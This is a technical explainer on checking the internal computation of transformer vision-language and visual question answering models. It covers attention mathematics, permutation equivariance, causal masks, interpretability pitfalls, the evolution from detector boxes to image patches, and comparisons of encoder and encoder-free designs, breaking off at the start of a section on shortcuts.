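# Verifying the internal computation of transformer-based vision and question-answering models

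## Visual questions, embeddings and attention: what there is to check

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a natural-language question about an image. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) proposed the open-ended version, in which questions and answers are free text, and released about 250,000 images with 760,000 questions and 10 million answers. The intended uses included helping visually impaired people. The task also suits automatic scoring because many answers are only a few words long.

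*VisQA* (Jaunet, Kervadec and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a photo with a knife in its lower part and the question "Is the knife in the top part of the photo?" The right answer is "No". A person would find the knife and compare its height with the middle of the photo. A model might do something similar, or it might rely on a shortcut, a statistical regularity that yields right answers without the computation the task requires. For example, if most training questions with this wording had the answer "No", the model could answer correctly from the wording alone. Both routes give the same output on this photo, so verifying the internal computation means examining the steps between input and answer to find out which route the model took.

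Most recent VQA models are transformers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced this type of neural network for machine translation, and later researchers adapted it to images.

### From tokens to an answer

A transformer processes its input as tokens. Each token is a word or piece of a word, an object that a detector has found in the image, or a small square of the image called a patch. Each token has an embedding, a vector that represents it (512 numbers long in the base model of Vaswani and colleagues). A word's initial embedding comes from a table with one entry per vocabulary item. For an object or a patch, a function computes the initial embedding from visual measurements. Training sets the numbers in both the table and the function.

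The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and then a small feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately, using the same weights for every token. The layer adds each result to the existing vector and rescales the sum. An embedding deep in the model is therefore roughly a running total of what the earlier layers have added.

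Which token's embedding is used to compute the answer depends on the model's design. Models with a fixed list of possible answers usually put a special token, which stands for no word, before the question. A small network turns the final embedding of that token into one logit, or raw score, per answer. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. If "No" has logit 3, "Yes" has logit 1 and every other answer is negligible, "No" gets probability $e^3/(e^3+e^1) \approx 0.88$. Today's vision-language models (VLMs) are mostly language models with image embeddings in their input, and they have no answer list. They write text one token at a time, using the final embedding of the last token so far to compute a logit for every item in the vocabulary.

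### Attention, step by step

Attention is the only place in a transformer where information passes from one token to another, which is why so many attempts at checking start there. The unit is the attention head. A head has three trained matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, and multiplies embeddings by them to get three kinds of vector: a query for each token that is to receive information, and a key and a value for each token that can supply it. The head takes the dot product of a query with every key, divides by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and applies the softmax. The results are weights that are positive and sum to 1. The head's output for the receiving token is the average of the values under those weights. With all the queries stacked as rows of a matrix $Q$, and the keys and values as rows of $K$ and $V$, the whole operation is

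$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V .$$

The table of weights, $\text{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d})$, is the head's attention map for that input. Vaswani and colleagues divided by $\sqrt{d}$ to help training, because they suspected that large dot products push the softmax into regions where gradients almost vanish. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$, so dot products tend to be larger in magnitude when $d$ is large.

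Each layer runs several heads in parallel (eight in the original transformer's base model, with $d=64$), and an output matrix $W_O$ combines their results. In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the same tokens, while in cross-attention the queries come from one kind of token and the keys and values from another. The original transformer used cross-attention to connect a translation to its source sentence. In VQA, cross-attention passes information from image objects to word embeddings and from words to object embeddings.

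This small cross-attention example uses invented numbers. The receiving token is the word "knife", with query $(2,0,1,1)$, so $d=4$. A detector has found a knife, a plate and a window in the photo. The first number in each object's value marks whether the object is a knife, and the second gives its vertical position, from 0 at the bottom of the photo to 1 at the top.

| Object | Key | Dot product | Divided by √4 | Weight | Value |
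|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| knife | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | (1, 0.2) |
| plate | (0, 2, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (0, 0.3) |
| window | (0, 2, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | (0, 0.9) |

The output for the word is $0.665\,(1,0.2)+0.245\,(0,0.3)+0.090\,(0,0.9)\approx(0.67,\,0.29)$. The word's embedding now contains a low height, which a later layer could use to raise the logit of "No". If the knife were at the top of the photo, with value $(1,0.9)$ and the same key, the output would be about $(0.67,\,0.75)$. The attention map would not change, because it contains only the weight given to each object and not the object's value.

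### Why attention treats its input as a set

The calculation did not use the order of the rows. The relevant property is permutation equivariance, which *Set Transformer* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2019) defines for a function $f$ on lists as $f(\pi x)=\pi f(x)$ for every reordering $\pi$. Reordering the inputs reorders the outputs in the same way and changes nothing else. A function is permutation invariant if reordering the inputs does not change its output.

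The proof for self-attention is short. Let the rows of $X$ be the embeddings, let $S=XW_QW_K^\top X^\top/\sqrt{d}$ be the scores, and let $P$ be a permutation matrix, so that $PX$ is the same list in another order. The scores for $PX$ are $PSP^\top$. The softmax works on each row separately and treats all entries of a row alike, so $\text{softmax}(PSP^\top)=P\,\text{softmax}(S)\,P^\top$. Multiply by the new values $PXW_V$, and since $P^\top P=I$,

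$$P\,\text{softmax}(S)\,P^\top P X W_V = P\,\text{softmax}(S)\,XW_V ,$$

which is the old output in the new order.

For example, if the knife and the window swap places in the table, the weights become 0.090, 0.245, 0.665 from top to bottom and the values move with them. The sum contains the same three products, so the word still receives $(0.67, 0.29)$. In self-attention among the three objects, the knife's output vector would be the same but would appear third instead of first.

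The feed-forward networks and the rescaling also preserve equivariance because they handle each token alone, and *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) extends the result to all layers by induction. If the model reads its answer from one special token, the answer does not depend on the order of the other tokens. Lee and colleagues built their network this way, with equivariant layers followed by attention from a trained "seed" vector that collects their outputs.

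This property is sensible for objects in an image. Zhang, Prügel-Bennett and Hare (2018) point out in *Learning Representations of Sets through Optimized Permutations* that a person, a table and a cat in a picture come in no particular order. The property would not work for words, because "Is the knife on the plate?" and "Is the plate on the knife?" would always get the same answer.

### Where the set description stops being exact

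Jaunet and colleagues describe transformers as learning relationships between the items of unordered sets, where each item has a learned embedding. The embeddings are "learned" in that training fixes the rules that produce the vectors, but the vectors also depend on the image and the question. "Unordered set" is exactly right for attention without position information, but working models differ from this description in two ways.

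Transformer models put position into the embeddings. Vaswani and colleagues added a vector of sines and cosines, different for each place in the sentence, to each word's embedding. *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* (2019) proves that trainable position vectors are enough to remove entirely the equivariance restriction, under which reordering the inputs only reorders the outputs. For image objects, Tan and Bansal (2019), in *LXMERT*, mix the coordinates of each object's bounding box into its embedding and leave the order of the list without meaning. Swapping two objects in the list therefore differs from swapping them in the photo, which changes their embeddings. The input can still be treated as a set if each element is a pair made of a feature and a position, as Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019) do in *Transformer Dissection*.

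The other departure, and the larger one, is the causal mask. Language models generate text from left to right, so they block each token from drawing on later ones. In a VLM the image tokens and text tokens form one long list, and *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference* (2025) writes the mask as adding $-\infty$ to the score between receiving token $i$ and supplying token $j$ whenever $j>i$. The softmax turns that into a weight of zero, so which tokens can supply information depends on their positions in the list, whatever the embeddings contain. The mask alone even gives the model some rough information about position, though *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) found that without position encodings it let a model learn only a bias towards the start of a sequence.

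Because of the mask, when the image comes before the question, as in the widely used LLaVA design, the embedding of the knife's patch is identical whether the question is about the knife or the window. Any computation specific to the question has to happen at the text tokens. The mask also prevents the first patch from receiving anything from other patches. Wu, Kim and Akata (2026), in *From Drop-off to Recovery*, trained LLaVA-type models with the usual mask and with one that lets image tokens draw on each other freely, then trained a simple classifier to name what each patch shows from its embedding. With the freer mask, accuracy at the first patch rose by 14.35 percentage points, and the gain shrank for later patches. Question-answering scores hardly changed, at 62.6 against 62.7 on GQA, a VQA benchmark, for the version with the CLIP image encoder. Two models can therefore have nearly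 the same benchmark score while their embeddings differ measurably. Not every VLM applies this mask to its input; Google's PaliGemma lets all image and prompt tokens draw on one another.

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested how much the order of image tokens matters by randomly shuffling them before they entered the language model in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Accuracy fell from 61.36% to 58.62% on GQA and by less than one point on three other benchmarks. They interpret this as a "bag-of-tokens" tendency. That seems fair for the language model, but the image encoder had already processed the patches in their original positions and could have encoded position in the embeddings. The benchmarks may also require little spatial information. When the researchers retrained the model with all 576 image tokens averaged into one, accuracy dropped by at most 8.5%.

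### Why the computation is hard to check

Every number in a transformer can be inspected, and the arithmetic is simple, but no step is labeled with its meaning. The worked example avoided this problem by stating that one number meant "knife" and another meant height. Nobody assigns these meanings in a trained model, and training rewards right answers regardless of what the intermediate numbers represent.

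The heads also have no fixed order. Li and Shen (2026) explain in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* that reordering the heads along with their matrices doesn't change an attention layer's output, because the output is a sum over heads. This symmetry is in the model's weights and is separate from the symmetry in its input tokens. Researchers can still study head 3 of a given trained model. But if a second training run from another random start produces a head with the same role, there is no reason to expect it to be head 3, so applying a finding about head 3 to the second model requires searching for the corresponding head.

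Single coordinates of an embedding have no fixed meaning either. Li and Shen show that, once the normalisation's weights have been folded into the neighbouring layers, one can rotate the whole embedding space and adjust the weights that read from it and write to it without changing the model's function. Rotating the axes of the example by 30 degrees changes the output from $(0.67, 0.29)$ to $(0.72, -0.08)$. A later layer can still recover the height, but from a direction that matches neither coordinate. In the feed-forward networks, one can reorder the hidden units, and in some designs rescale them, without changing the function, but a general rotation would change it. A single hidden unit is therefore a somewhat better candidate for having a meaning of its own.

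The same slack affects measurements. Doubling a head's query weights and halving its key weights leaves every dot product unchanged. In the example, $(4,0,2,2)\cdot(1,0,0,0)$ is still 4. The attention map and the answer stay the same, but the gradient with respect to the query weights halves and the gradient with respect to the key weights doubles. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) concludes that a ranking of heads by the size of such gradients can differ between two copies of a model that compute the same thing.

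### Three aims that share the name "verification"

People who say they are verifying a model may have quite different goals. Many want to describe what it seems to compute. They look at attention maps or embeddings and propose an account, for instance that one head links the word "knife" to the knife in the image and a later layer extracts its height. Such an account can fit everything they observed and still be wrong, because those observations don't show that the answer depends on that head.

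An intervention can test the account by replacing the height that the head passes on with the height of something near the top of the photo, and leaving the rest alone. If the account is correct, the model should then answer "Yes". If it still answers "No", either the account is wrong or the same information has another route through the model. If the answer changes to "Yes", this supports the account, but only for the inputs and the kind of change tested.

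A proof covers inputs that nobody has tried, but that is the only respect in which it is the strongest of these results. A typical certificate states that the answer stays "No" for every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most some small amount. This is what "verification" usually means in computer science. Such a proof may not show how the model reaches its answer, since a model that answers "No" to everything would also satisfy the certificate.

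Descriptions should be judged by their faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausible if it convinces people. An explanation can have either property without the other. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model reached it. They suggest this may be the worst case. In the knife example, a heat map that highlights the knife is plausible whether or not the model relied on that part of the image.

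Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, since people who could recognise the true explanation would already understand the model. They also identify one assumption behind the existing tests as being that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently is unfaithful. This is doubtful as a general rule, because a model that uses a shortcut and one that actually compares heights can give the same answers on every photo in a test set. The assumption makes a much stronger case against gradient rankings for the rescaled heads above, where the rankings can differ even though the attention maps, head outputs and answers all agree.

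Any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out, so a determined critic can nearly always find an input on which it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want to grade how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs, rather than give a yes-or-no verdict.

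## How transformers moved from text to detected objects and then to pixels

What there is to check inside a transformer depends on what its tokens represent. In the original 2017 transformer, each token was a piece of text. By 2019, VQA models also had tokens for detected objects, and since 2020 most image models have used patches of pixels instead. The attention formula has barely changed, so a checking method built for one kind of token usually runs on another, but its output may mean something quite different.

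### Text

The translation model of Vaswani and colleagues used an encoder to process the source sentence and a decoder to generate the translation, with cross-attention connecting the two. Later models mostly kept only one of these parts. GPT-style language models are decoders without cross-attention, and BERT, which Devlin and colleagues introduced in 2018, is an encoder.

Researchers later applied BERT's training method to images. Because labelled examples are scarce for most language tasks but plain text is plentiful, Devlin and colleagues first trained the network on unlabelled text. They picked 15% of the tokens at random, replaced most of them with a mask token, and trained the network to predict the originals from the words on both sides. In a second task, the network predicted whether one sentence had followed another in the source text. After this pretraining came fine-tuning, in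 which they attached a small output layer to the special token at the start of the text and trained the whole network on the target task. The base version of BERT has 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and embeddings of 768 numbers, and several of the image models below have the same sizes.

### Objects from a detector

A transformer takes a list of vectors as input, and object detectors could already produce one from an image. In *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering*, Anderson and colleagues (2018) used a detector called Faster R-CNN. It is a convolutional network, which slides small trained filters over the image, and it proposes boxes and names what is in each. For every box, they kept a vector of 2,048 numbers that summarises the appearance of its contents. They called this bottom-up attention because the detector picks regions without using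 the question. Their VQA model, which was not a transformer, weighted the boxes once according to the question and used the weighted average of their vectors to predict the answer.

MCAN (Yu and colleagues, 2019) put the same kind of boxes through transformer layers. The question goes through six layers of self-attention. The objects then go through another six layers, each with self-attention among the objects followed by cross-attention to the finished word embeddings. Information flows only from words to objects until the end, when the model condenses each side into one vector and combines the two. MCAN reached 70.6% on the VQA benchmark with no pretraining on pairs of images and text.

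Four models that appeared in August and September 2019 (ViLBERT, VisualBERT, LXMERT and UNITER) adapted BERT's training method to text paired with boxes from an object detector. Part of the input was hidden, and the transformers were trained to fill it in. VisualBERT hides only words, while the others hide objects too. UNITER never hides words and objects in the same example, because if both the word "knife" and the box around the knife were hidden, the model would have little left to predict either from.

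### One question through LXMERT

LXMERT is worth following in detail because it has separate parts and few inputs. The example is again the photo with a knife near the bottom and the question "Is the knife in the top part of the photo?"

The detector runs first and returns 36 boxes, a number that Tan and Bansal fix for every image. Each box $j$ comes with its 2,048-number appearance vector $f_j$ and its coordinates $p_j$. Two trained linear maps turn these into vectors of length 768, and the object's initial embedding is their average,

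$$v_j=\tfrac12\big[\text{LN}(W_F f_j+b_F)+\text{LN}(W_P p_j+b_P)\big],$$

where LN is layer normalisation. It rescales each vector before the sum, so that neither appearance nor position swamps the other. The detector's name for the object ("knife") is not part of this input. On the text side, the ten words, the question mark and a special token at each end give 13 tokens, each with a word vector plus a vector for its place in the sentence.

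The words then go through nine layers of self-attention and the objects through five. The words and objects don't exchange information yet, so the object embeddings at this stage would be the same for any question about the photo. Tan and Bansal gave the words more layers to balance the 101-layer detector that had already processed the image.

Five cross-modal layers follow. In each one, every word attends to the objects and every object attends to the words, using the embeddings from the previous layer. Then the words attend to one another, the objects do the same, and a feed-forward network processes each token. The embedding of "knife" could pick up the position of the right box in these layers. After the fifth layer, a classifier predicts the answer from the special token in front of the question.

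The answer comes from a token on the text side, and in the fifth cross-modal layer the text side uses object embeddings from the fourth. The fifth layer's attention maps from objects to words and between objects therefore can't influence the answer to any question, though a visualisation tool will display them like all the others.

Before fine-tuning on VQA, Tan and Bansal pretrained the network on five tasks:

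- Predict hidden words, as in BERT. Their example is a sentence in which the hidden word is "carrot", which is hard to guess from the text and obvious from the picture.
- Reproduce the appearance vector of a hidden object, after replacing it with zeros in the input.
- Predict the label of a hidden object.
- Decide whether a sentence belongs to the image. Half the time it comes from a different one.
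- Answer a question about the image, choosing from 9,500 answers.

The training set had 9.18 million sentence-image pairs, but only 180,000 distinct images. The labels in the third task came from the detector because the human annotations in the source datasets used inconsistent categories. Tan and Bansal acknowledge that these labels are noisy but found that they helped. The detector's mistakes therefore entered the model twice, as input and as training targets.

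LXMERT scored 72.5% on VQA and 60.3% on GQA. Starting from BERT's trained weights made the pretraining worse. Tan and Bansal attribute this to BERT's ability to predict hidden words fairly well from text alone, which leaves less pressure to learn connections to the image.

### One stream or two

LXMERT and ViLBERT are two-stream models, which process words and objects in separate layers with separate weights and connect them through cross-attention. VisualBERT and UNITER are one-stream models, which put words and objects into a single sequence and run ordinary self-attention over it. Every token can attend to every other from the first layer, and the same matrices produce queries, keys and values for both words and objects.

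The choice changes what an attention weight means, because the softmax makes the weights sum to 1 across everything in the list. In the earlier cross-attention example, the list contained only objects. The knife, plate and window had scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the knife got a weight of 0.665. Suppose a one-stream model computes the same three scores but its list also contains two words with scores of 3 and 2. The exponentials of the object scores add up to 11.1 and those of the word scores to 27.5, so the knife's weight drops to $7.39/38.6\approx0.19$. The knife still gets 2.7 times the weight of the plate, but the three objects together get only 0.29, and the rest goes to the words.

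In a two-stream model, the attention weights on the objects always sum to 1, even when no object is relevant, so a large weight on the knife shows only that it outscored the other 35 boxes. In a one-stream model, the total weight on objects gives a rough idea of how much a head draws on the image, though the size of the value vectors also matters.

The original scores don't show which design answers questions better, because the models were trained on different data. ViLBERT learned from about three million captioned web images, while LXMERT's pretraining data included questions from the VQA training set. In *Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked*, Bugliarello and colleagues (2021) retrained five such models under the same conditions and found that training data and settings explained most of the differences in reported results.

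### From pixels to patches

A detector is slow, and a VQA model that relies on one gets no information about regions the detector failed to propose. Using pixels as tokens would avoid the detector but make attention maps very large, because attention compares every token with every other. An image of 224 by 224 pixels would have 50,176 tokens, so a single attention map would contain about 2.5 billion weights.

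*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) reviews how early attempts avoided this computation. The Image Transformer (Parmar and colleagues, 2018) let each pixel attend only to nearby pixels. Ramachandran and colleagues showed in 2019 that such local attention can replace all the convolutions in an image network. Image GPT (Chen and colleagues, 2020) kept full attention but reduced the image's resolution and range of colours. It was trained to predict pixels, without labels, yet a linear classifier trained on its internal embeddings correctly identified the main object in up to 72% of photos from ImageNet, the standard test of image classification, which has 1,000 categories.

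Carion and colleagues (2020) applied a transformer to detection itself. Their model, DETR, still starts with a convolutional network, whose output is a grid of vectors. A transformer encoder processes the grid, and a decoder turns 100 trained vectors into 100 predictions, each either a box with a label or "no object". Since the objects in a photo have no order, it would make no sense to compare the first prediction with the first object on the annotator's list. DETR's training therefore pads the list with "no object" entries $y_i$ and finds the one-to-one matching with the predictions $\hat y$ that costs least,

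$$\hat\sigma=\arg\min_\sigma\sum_i \mathcal L_{\text{match}}\big(y_i,\hat y_{\sigma(i)}\big),$$

where $\sigma$ ranges over all orderings of the predictions. The training loss then compares each entry with its match. If two of the output boxes swap places, the loss does not change, so DETR's output is a set as well.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues did without the convolutional network. Their vision transformer (ViT) changes as little as possible in the text version and uses patches as its words. In the base model with 16-pixel patches, a photo of 224 by 224 pixels goes through these steps:

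1. Cut the photo into a grid of 14 by 14 squares, which gives 196 patches. Each has 16 × 16 pixels with 3 colour values, so 768 numbers.
2. Multiply each patch, written as one long row $x^i$, by the same trained matrix $E$ to get an embedding. The embeddings in this model also happen to have 768 numbers.
3. Put a trained class token, which stands for no part of the image, at the front of the list, making 197 tokens.
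4. Add a trained position vector to each token.
5. Run 12 layers with 12 heads each, without any mask.
6. Read the class from the final embedding of the class token.

The first four steps amount to one line,

$$z_0=[\,x_{\text{class}};\;x^1E;\;x^2E;\;\dots;\;x^{196}E\,]+E_{\text{pos}} .$$

The position vectors in $E_{\text{pos}}$ start with no information about how the patches are laid out, so the model has to learn during training that, for example, patch 15 lies directly under patch 1. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also tried position vectors that encoded each patch's row and column, but saw no significant gain.

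Every layer of a convolutional network is built to combine information from nearby pixels, whereas ViT has to learn from data how pixels relate. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained ViT on only the 1.3 million images of ImageNet, it scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size, and the large version did worse than the base version. After they pretrained it on 303 million images from an internal Google dataset, the large version reached 87.76% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 87.54% for a big convolutional network trained on the same images, and needed about a fifteenth of the processor time.

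The 16-pixel patch limits computation, but attention doesn't require it. Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *An Image is Worth More Than 16×16 Patches*, trained ordinary transformers with one token per pixel and got strong results in classification, reconstructing hidden parts of images and image generation. They kept computation manageable by using small inputs, such as ImageNet photos reduced to 28 by 28 pixels. These models don't group neighbouring pixels in advance, so they learn any use of neighbourhoods from training. The method isn't a practical replacement for patches, because halving the width of a patch multiplies the number of attention weights by 16.

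### Patches alongside words

ViLT (Kim, Son and Kim, 2021) brought patches to VQA. It is a one-stream model like UNITER, but it takes 32-pixel patches, passed through a single linear map, instead of detected objects. It scored about 71% on VQA, a point or two below UNITER, and ran tens of times faster because it didn't need an object detector.

What most later models use, though, is a vision transformer that someone has already trained on images with text. The best known is CLIP (Radford and colleagues, 2021), whose training used 400 million images and their accompanying text from the web. One network turns an image into a single vector and another turns a text into a vector of the same length. In a batch of $N$ pairs, let $u_i$ be the vector of image $i$ and $t_j$ the vector of text $j$, both scaled to length 1. The loss for image $i$ is

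$$-\log\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot t_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(u_i\cdot t_j/\tau)},$$

where $\tau$ is a trained number that controls how sharply the softmax separates good matches from bad ones. A second term does the same for each text against all the images. Training therefore pulls each image towards its own text and away from the other texts in the batch, of which there were more than 32,000. No list of categories is necessary. Only one vector per image enters this loss (researchers have since split that vector into contributions from single heads and patches), so the embeddings of the individual patches get their training indirectly, through their effect on it.

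LLaVA (Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses the patch embeddings instead of that one vector. A trained matrix converts each of them to the length of a word embedding in Vicuna, an open language model, and the results go into Vicuna's input along with the embedded text. Liu and colleagues first trained only the matrix, on about 600,000 captioned images, with CLIP and Vicuna frozen. They then trained the matrix and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions and replies about images. LLaVA-1.5 replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network. *Counting Circuits* (2026) describes CLIP in this design as a visual tokenizer, which is apt, although the tokens aren't words. The language model receives vectors where it would normally receive the embeddings of vocabulary items, and these vectors need not be close to any of those embeddings.

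The version of CLIP in LLaVA-1.5 cuts a 336 × 336 pixel image into 14 × 14 pixel patches, giving 24 × 24 = 576 image tokens, compared with perhaps a dozen tokens for a question.

### How open models take in images in 2026

Most current open VLMs keep LLaVA's three parts: an image encoder, a small connecting network and a language model. They differ mainly in how many tokens they use to represent an image and where those tokens enter the language model.

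The first Qwen-VL, from Alibaba, resized every image to 448 by 448 pixels and condensed it into a fixed number of tokens (*Not All Error Yields to Scale*, 2026). Qwen3-VL keeps roughly the original resolution, so a larger image yields more tokens. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the model's encoder is SigLIP 2, which was trained, like CLIP, to match images with text. The connecting network merges each 2 × 2 block of patches into one token. Qwen3-VL also adds vectors from three depths of the encoder to the image tokens' embeddings in the first three layers of the language model.

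That last idea comes from *DeepStack* (2024), where the later entries carry finer detail from close-up crops of the image. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that in Qwen3-VL, the later entries instead cover the same grid as the first and differ in how far the encoder had processed the image. Either way, image information reaches the language model by more than one route, so blanking out the image tokens at the input does not remove all of it.

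Google's Gemma 3 split each 896 × 896 pixel image into 4,096 patches and averaged them down to 256 tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Its successor, Gemma 4, keeps the shape of the original image and lets the user choose a limit between 70 and 1,120 tokens. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes two front ends. Most sizes use a vision transformer with 16-pixel patches and average its output over 3 × 3 blocks. This transformer was kept frozen while the language model trained. The 12-billion-parameter model has no image encoder. It cuts the image into squares of 48 × 48 pixels, multiplies the 6,912 values in each by one matrix, adds a vector for the position and passes the result to the language model.

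Kimi K3, released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Its image encoder accounts for 401 million of them, according to the *Kimi K3* model card. AI4Industry's *MoonViT-V2*, a repackaged copy of that encoder, lists 27 layers and 14-pixel patches, which are later merged in 2 × 2 groups. An image at the maximum size of about 3,584 by 3,584 pixels therefore becomes 16,384 tokens. Unlike SigLIP 2, this encoder was trained from random weights together with the language model, with next-token prediction as the only objective.

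### Whether a separate encoder is needed

These models differ in whether the image encoder is pretrained, trained jointly with the rest of the model, or left out. Thinking Machines Lab released its model Inkling as "encoder-free" but later gave Inkling 2 Small an encoder with 292 million parameters. Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) report this change in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* and note that comparing published models can't show what the encoder contributes, because the models differ in data, compute and architecture all at once.

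Their own study, from Meta and New York University, separates three things that a pretrained encoder supplies together. It brings knowledge from earlier training on images. It has parameters that only image tokens use. And it does its work before image and text meet. Brown and colleagues trained every model from scratch, including the language model, on data from the same sources, and compared them at equal lifetime compute,

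$$C_{\text{lifetime}}=\sum_{s} C_s ,$$

where $C_s$ is the computation spent in training stage $s$. Earlier comparisons often treated the pretraining of an encoder as free. Here, a model that spends 15% of its budget on pretraining an encoder has 15% less for everything else. The score is an average over 16 VQA benchmarks, after the same final round of training on instructions.

Pretraining the encoder did little to improve results. With a language model of 1.7 billion parameters, encoders pretrained in four different ways did about as well as one trained jointly from scratch when pretraining took up no more than 15% of the budget, and clearly worse when it took up 60%. Brown and colleagues also ran a version in which pretraining did not count toward the budget. Longer pretraining raised the encoder's ImageNet accuracy from 80.4% to 84.4%, but the best VQA score came after the shortest pretraining,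 and an encoder with no pretraining matched that score.

Parameters reserved for images made a large difference. The models in the table all use the same 1.7-billion-parameter language model and the same compute, and all except the one in the second row have 0.4 billion extra parameters.

| Where the extra parameters are | Which tokens use them | VQA average (%) | Text-reading and chart questions (%) |
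|---|---|---|---|
| Separate encoder | image | 44.4 | 38.2 |
| None (encoder-free) | – | 39.0 | 25.2 |
| Wider language model | all | 38.6 | 29.3 |
| Narrow modules in every layer | image | 39.4 | 31.3 |
| Modules in layers 21–28 | image | 35.1 | 23.3 |
| Modules in layers 1–8 | image | 45.0 | 36.0 |
| Modules in layers 1–8 | all | 42.3 | 30.8 |

The encoder-free model trails by more than five points, and making its language model wider does not help, so the gap is not a matter of total size. The modules in the lower rows are extra feed-forward networks inside the language model. For token $i$ with embedding $h_i$, the update is

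$$h_i'=h_i+F(N(h_i))+m_i\,\Delta F(N(h_i)),$$

where $N$ is a normalisation, $F$ is the feed-forward network that all tokens share, and $\Delta F$ is the extra one. In the image-only versions, $m_i$ is 1 for image tokens and 0 for text. Placed in the first eight layers, these modules do as well as a separate encoder. Placed in the last eight, they do worse than nothing. Brown and colleagues suspect that image tokens gain most from separate processing while they are still close to raw pixels. Their measurements of how the embeddings change from layer to layer fit this: with early modules, image tokens change mostly in the first eight layers and little afterwards, while the encoder-free model keeps changing them through layers 4 to 13.

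At each of five language model sizes, from 0.6 to 6.4 billion parameters, the encoder-free model needed about three times the compute to match the one with an encoder.

Two other studies are less favourable to encoders. Shukor and colleagues (2025) found that encoder-free models matched or slightly beat models with encoders. Brown and colleagues attribute this to a learning rate that was probably too low for the encoder, and to a measure that averaged image captioning with plain text, where the designs don't differ. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, found that encoder-free models needed about 1.6 times as much compute at the top of the range they tested. But the gap was shrinking, and they extrapolate that it closes at around $6\times10^{21}$ operations, or about twice that for models trained on five times the usual amount of data.

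The gap remained even in Brown and colleagues' longest runs, which used $2.9\times10^{22}$ operations. This counts against Chen and colleagues' prediction, though less than it seems to. Chen and colleagues count only the compute spent on batches with images, while 70% of the sequences in Brown and colleagues' mixture were pure text. The longest runs also trained fairly small models on a lot of data, and Chen and colleagues expect the crossover to come later in that case. They also predict that models will catch up soonest on science questions, which depend mostly on language, and much later on reading text in images, where the gap in the table above is largest.

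On InfographicVQA, a benchmark of questions about information graphics, cutting the limit from 1,120 image tokens to 280 lowered the score of Gemma 4's encoder-free 12-billion-parameter model by 29.7 points, from 88.4 to 58.7. The scores of the four Gemma 4 models with encoders, including two much smaller ones, fell by between 9 and 19 points. On MMMU Pro, a test of college-level questions with images, the encoder-free model's score fell by only 1.4 points. These results are what one would expect if fine print is the hardest thing to handle without an encoder, but the models differ in more than their front ends, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

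Chen and colleagues found that the early layers of an encoder-free language model learn to do the visual processing that an encoder would otherwise do, and that they learn it rather suddenly during training. In one model, the share of attention going to image tokens in layer 12 rose from 0.217 to 0.645 during the short period when the loss on image data fell sharply. Someone who checked such a model by studying only its middle and late layers would miss most of its visual processing.

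### Named boxes became unnamed patches

With LXMERT, a researcher can print the detector's label next to each column of an attention map and see, for example, that most of the attention weight from the word "knife" falls on the box labelled "knife". The label may be wrong, and detector errors are one reason models fall back on shortcuts. The labels also only help the reader, since LXMERT itself receives 2,048 numbers and a position for each box. Still, each image token corresponds to something a person would call an object.

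Patches have no labels, so anyone who claims that a head attends to a knife must first decide, by hand or with another model, which patches count as the knife. A knife lying across the photo may cover parts of ten patches, most of which also show some table, and a small knife may share one patch with the edge of a plate. Merging patches makes the units coarser still, and one token in Gemma 4 covers 48 by 48 pixels of the resized image. After the first layer of a vision transformer, the embedding at a patch's position can also contain information from anywhere in the image.

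LXMERT's detector is a separate, frozen program, so an analysis of LXMERT can start only from the boxes the detector outputs. A patch-based model computes its answer from the pixels in one continuous calculation. Researchers can therefore compute how a small change in any pixel would affect the logit of "No", and a certificate about pixel changes can cover the whole model.

The number of attention weights to inspect grew, however. For the knife question, a head in LXMERT in which words attend to objects has a map of 13 × 36 = 468 weights, few enough to read one by one. The 12-layer, 12-head vision transformer has 197 tokens, so it produces 144 maps of 38,809 weights each, or about 5.6 million weights for a single photo alone. The classifier uses only the class token, so in the last layer only that token's row of each map affects the result (2,364 of 465,708 weights), but any weight in the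 earlier layers might affect it.

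## Changing the image or the question and watching the answer

The easiest way to check a model is to change the image or the question, run the model again and compare the answers. This doesn't require the model's attention weights, so it works on any model that accepts queries, including commercial ones whose internals are secret.

### Shortcuts

Most photos of bananas show yellow ones, so a model that answers "yellow" to "What color is the banana?" without using the photo will nearly always be right. This shortcut fails on photos of green bananas, but an ordinary test set contains few of them.

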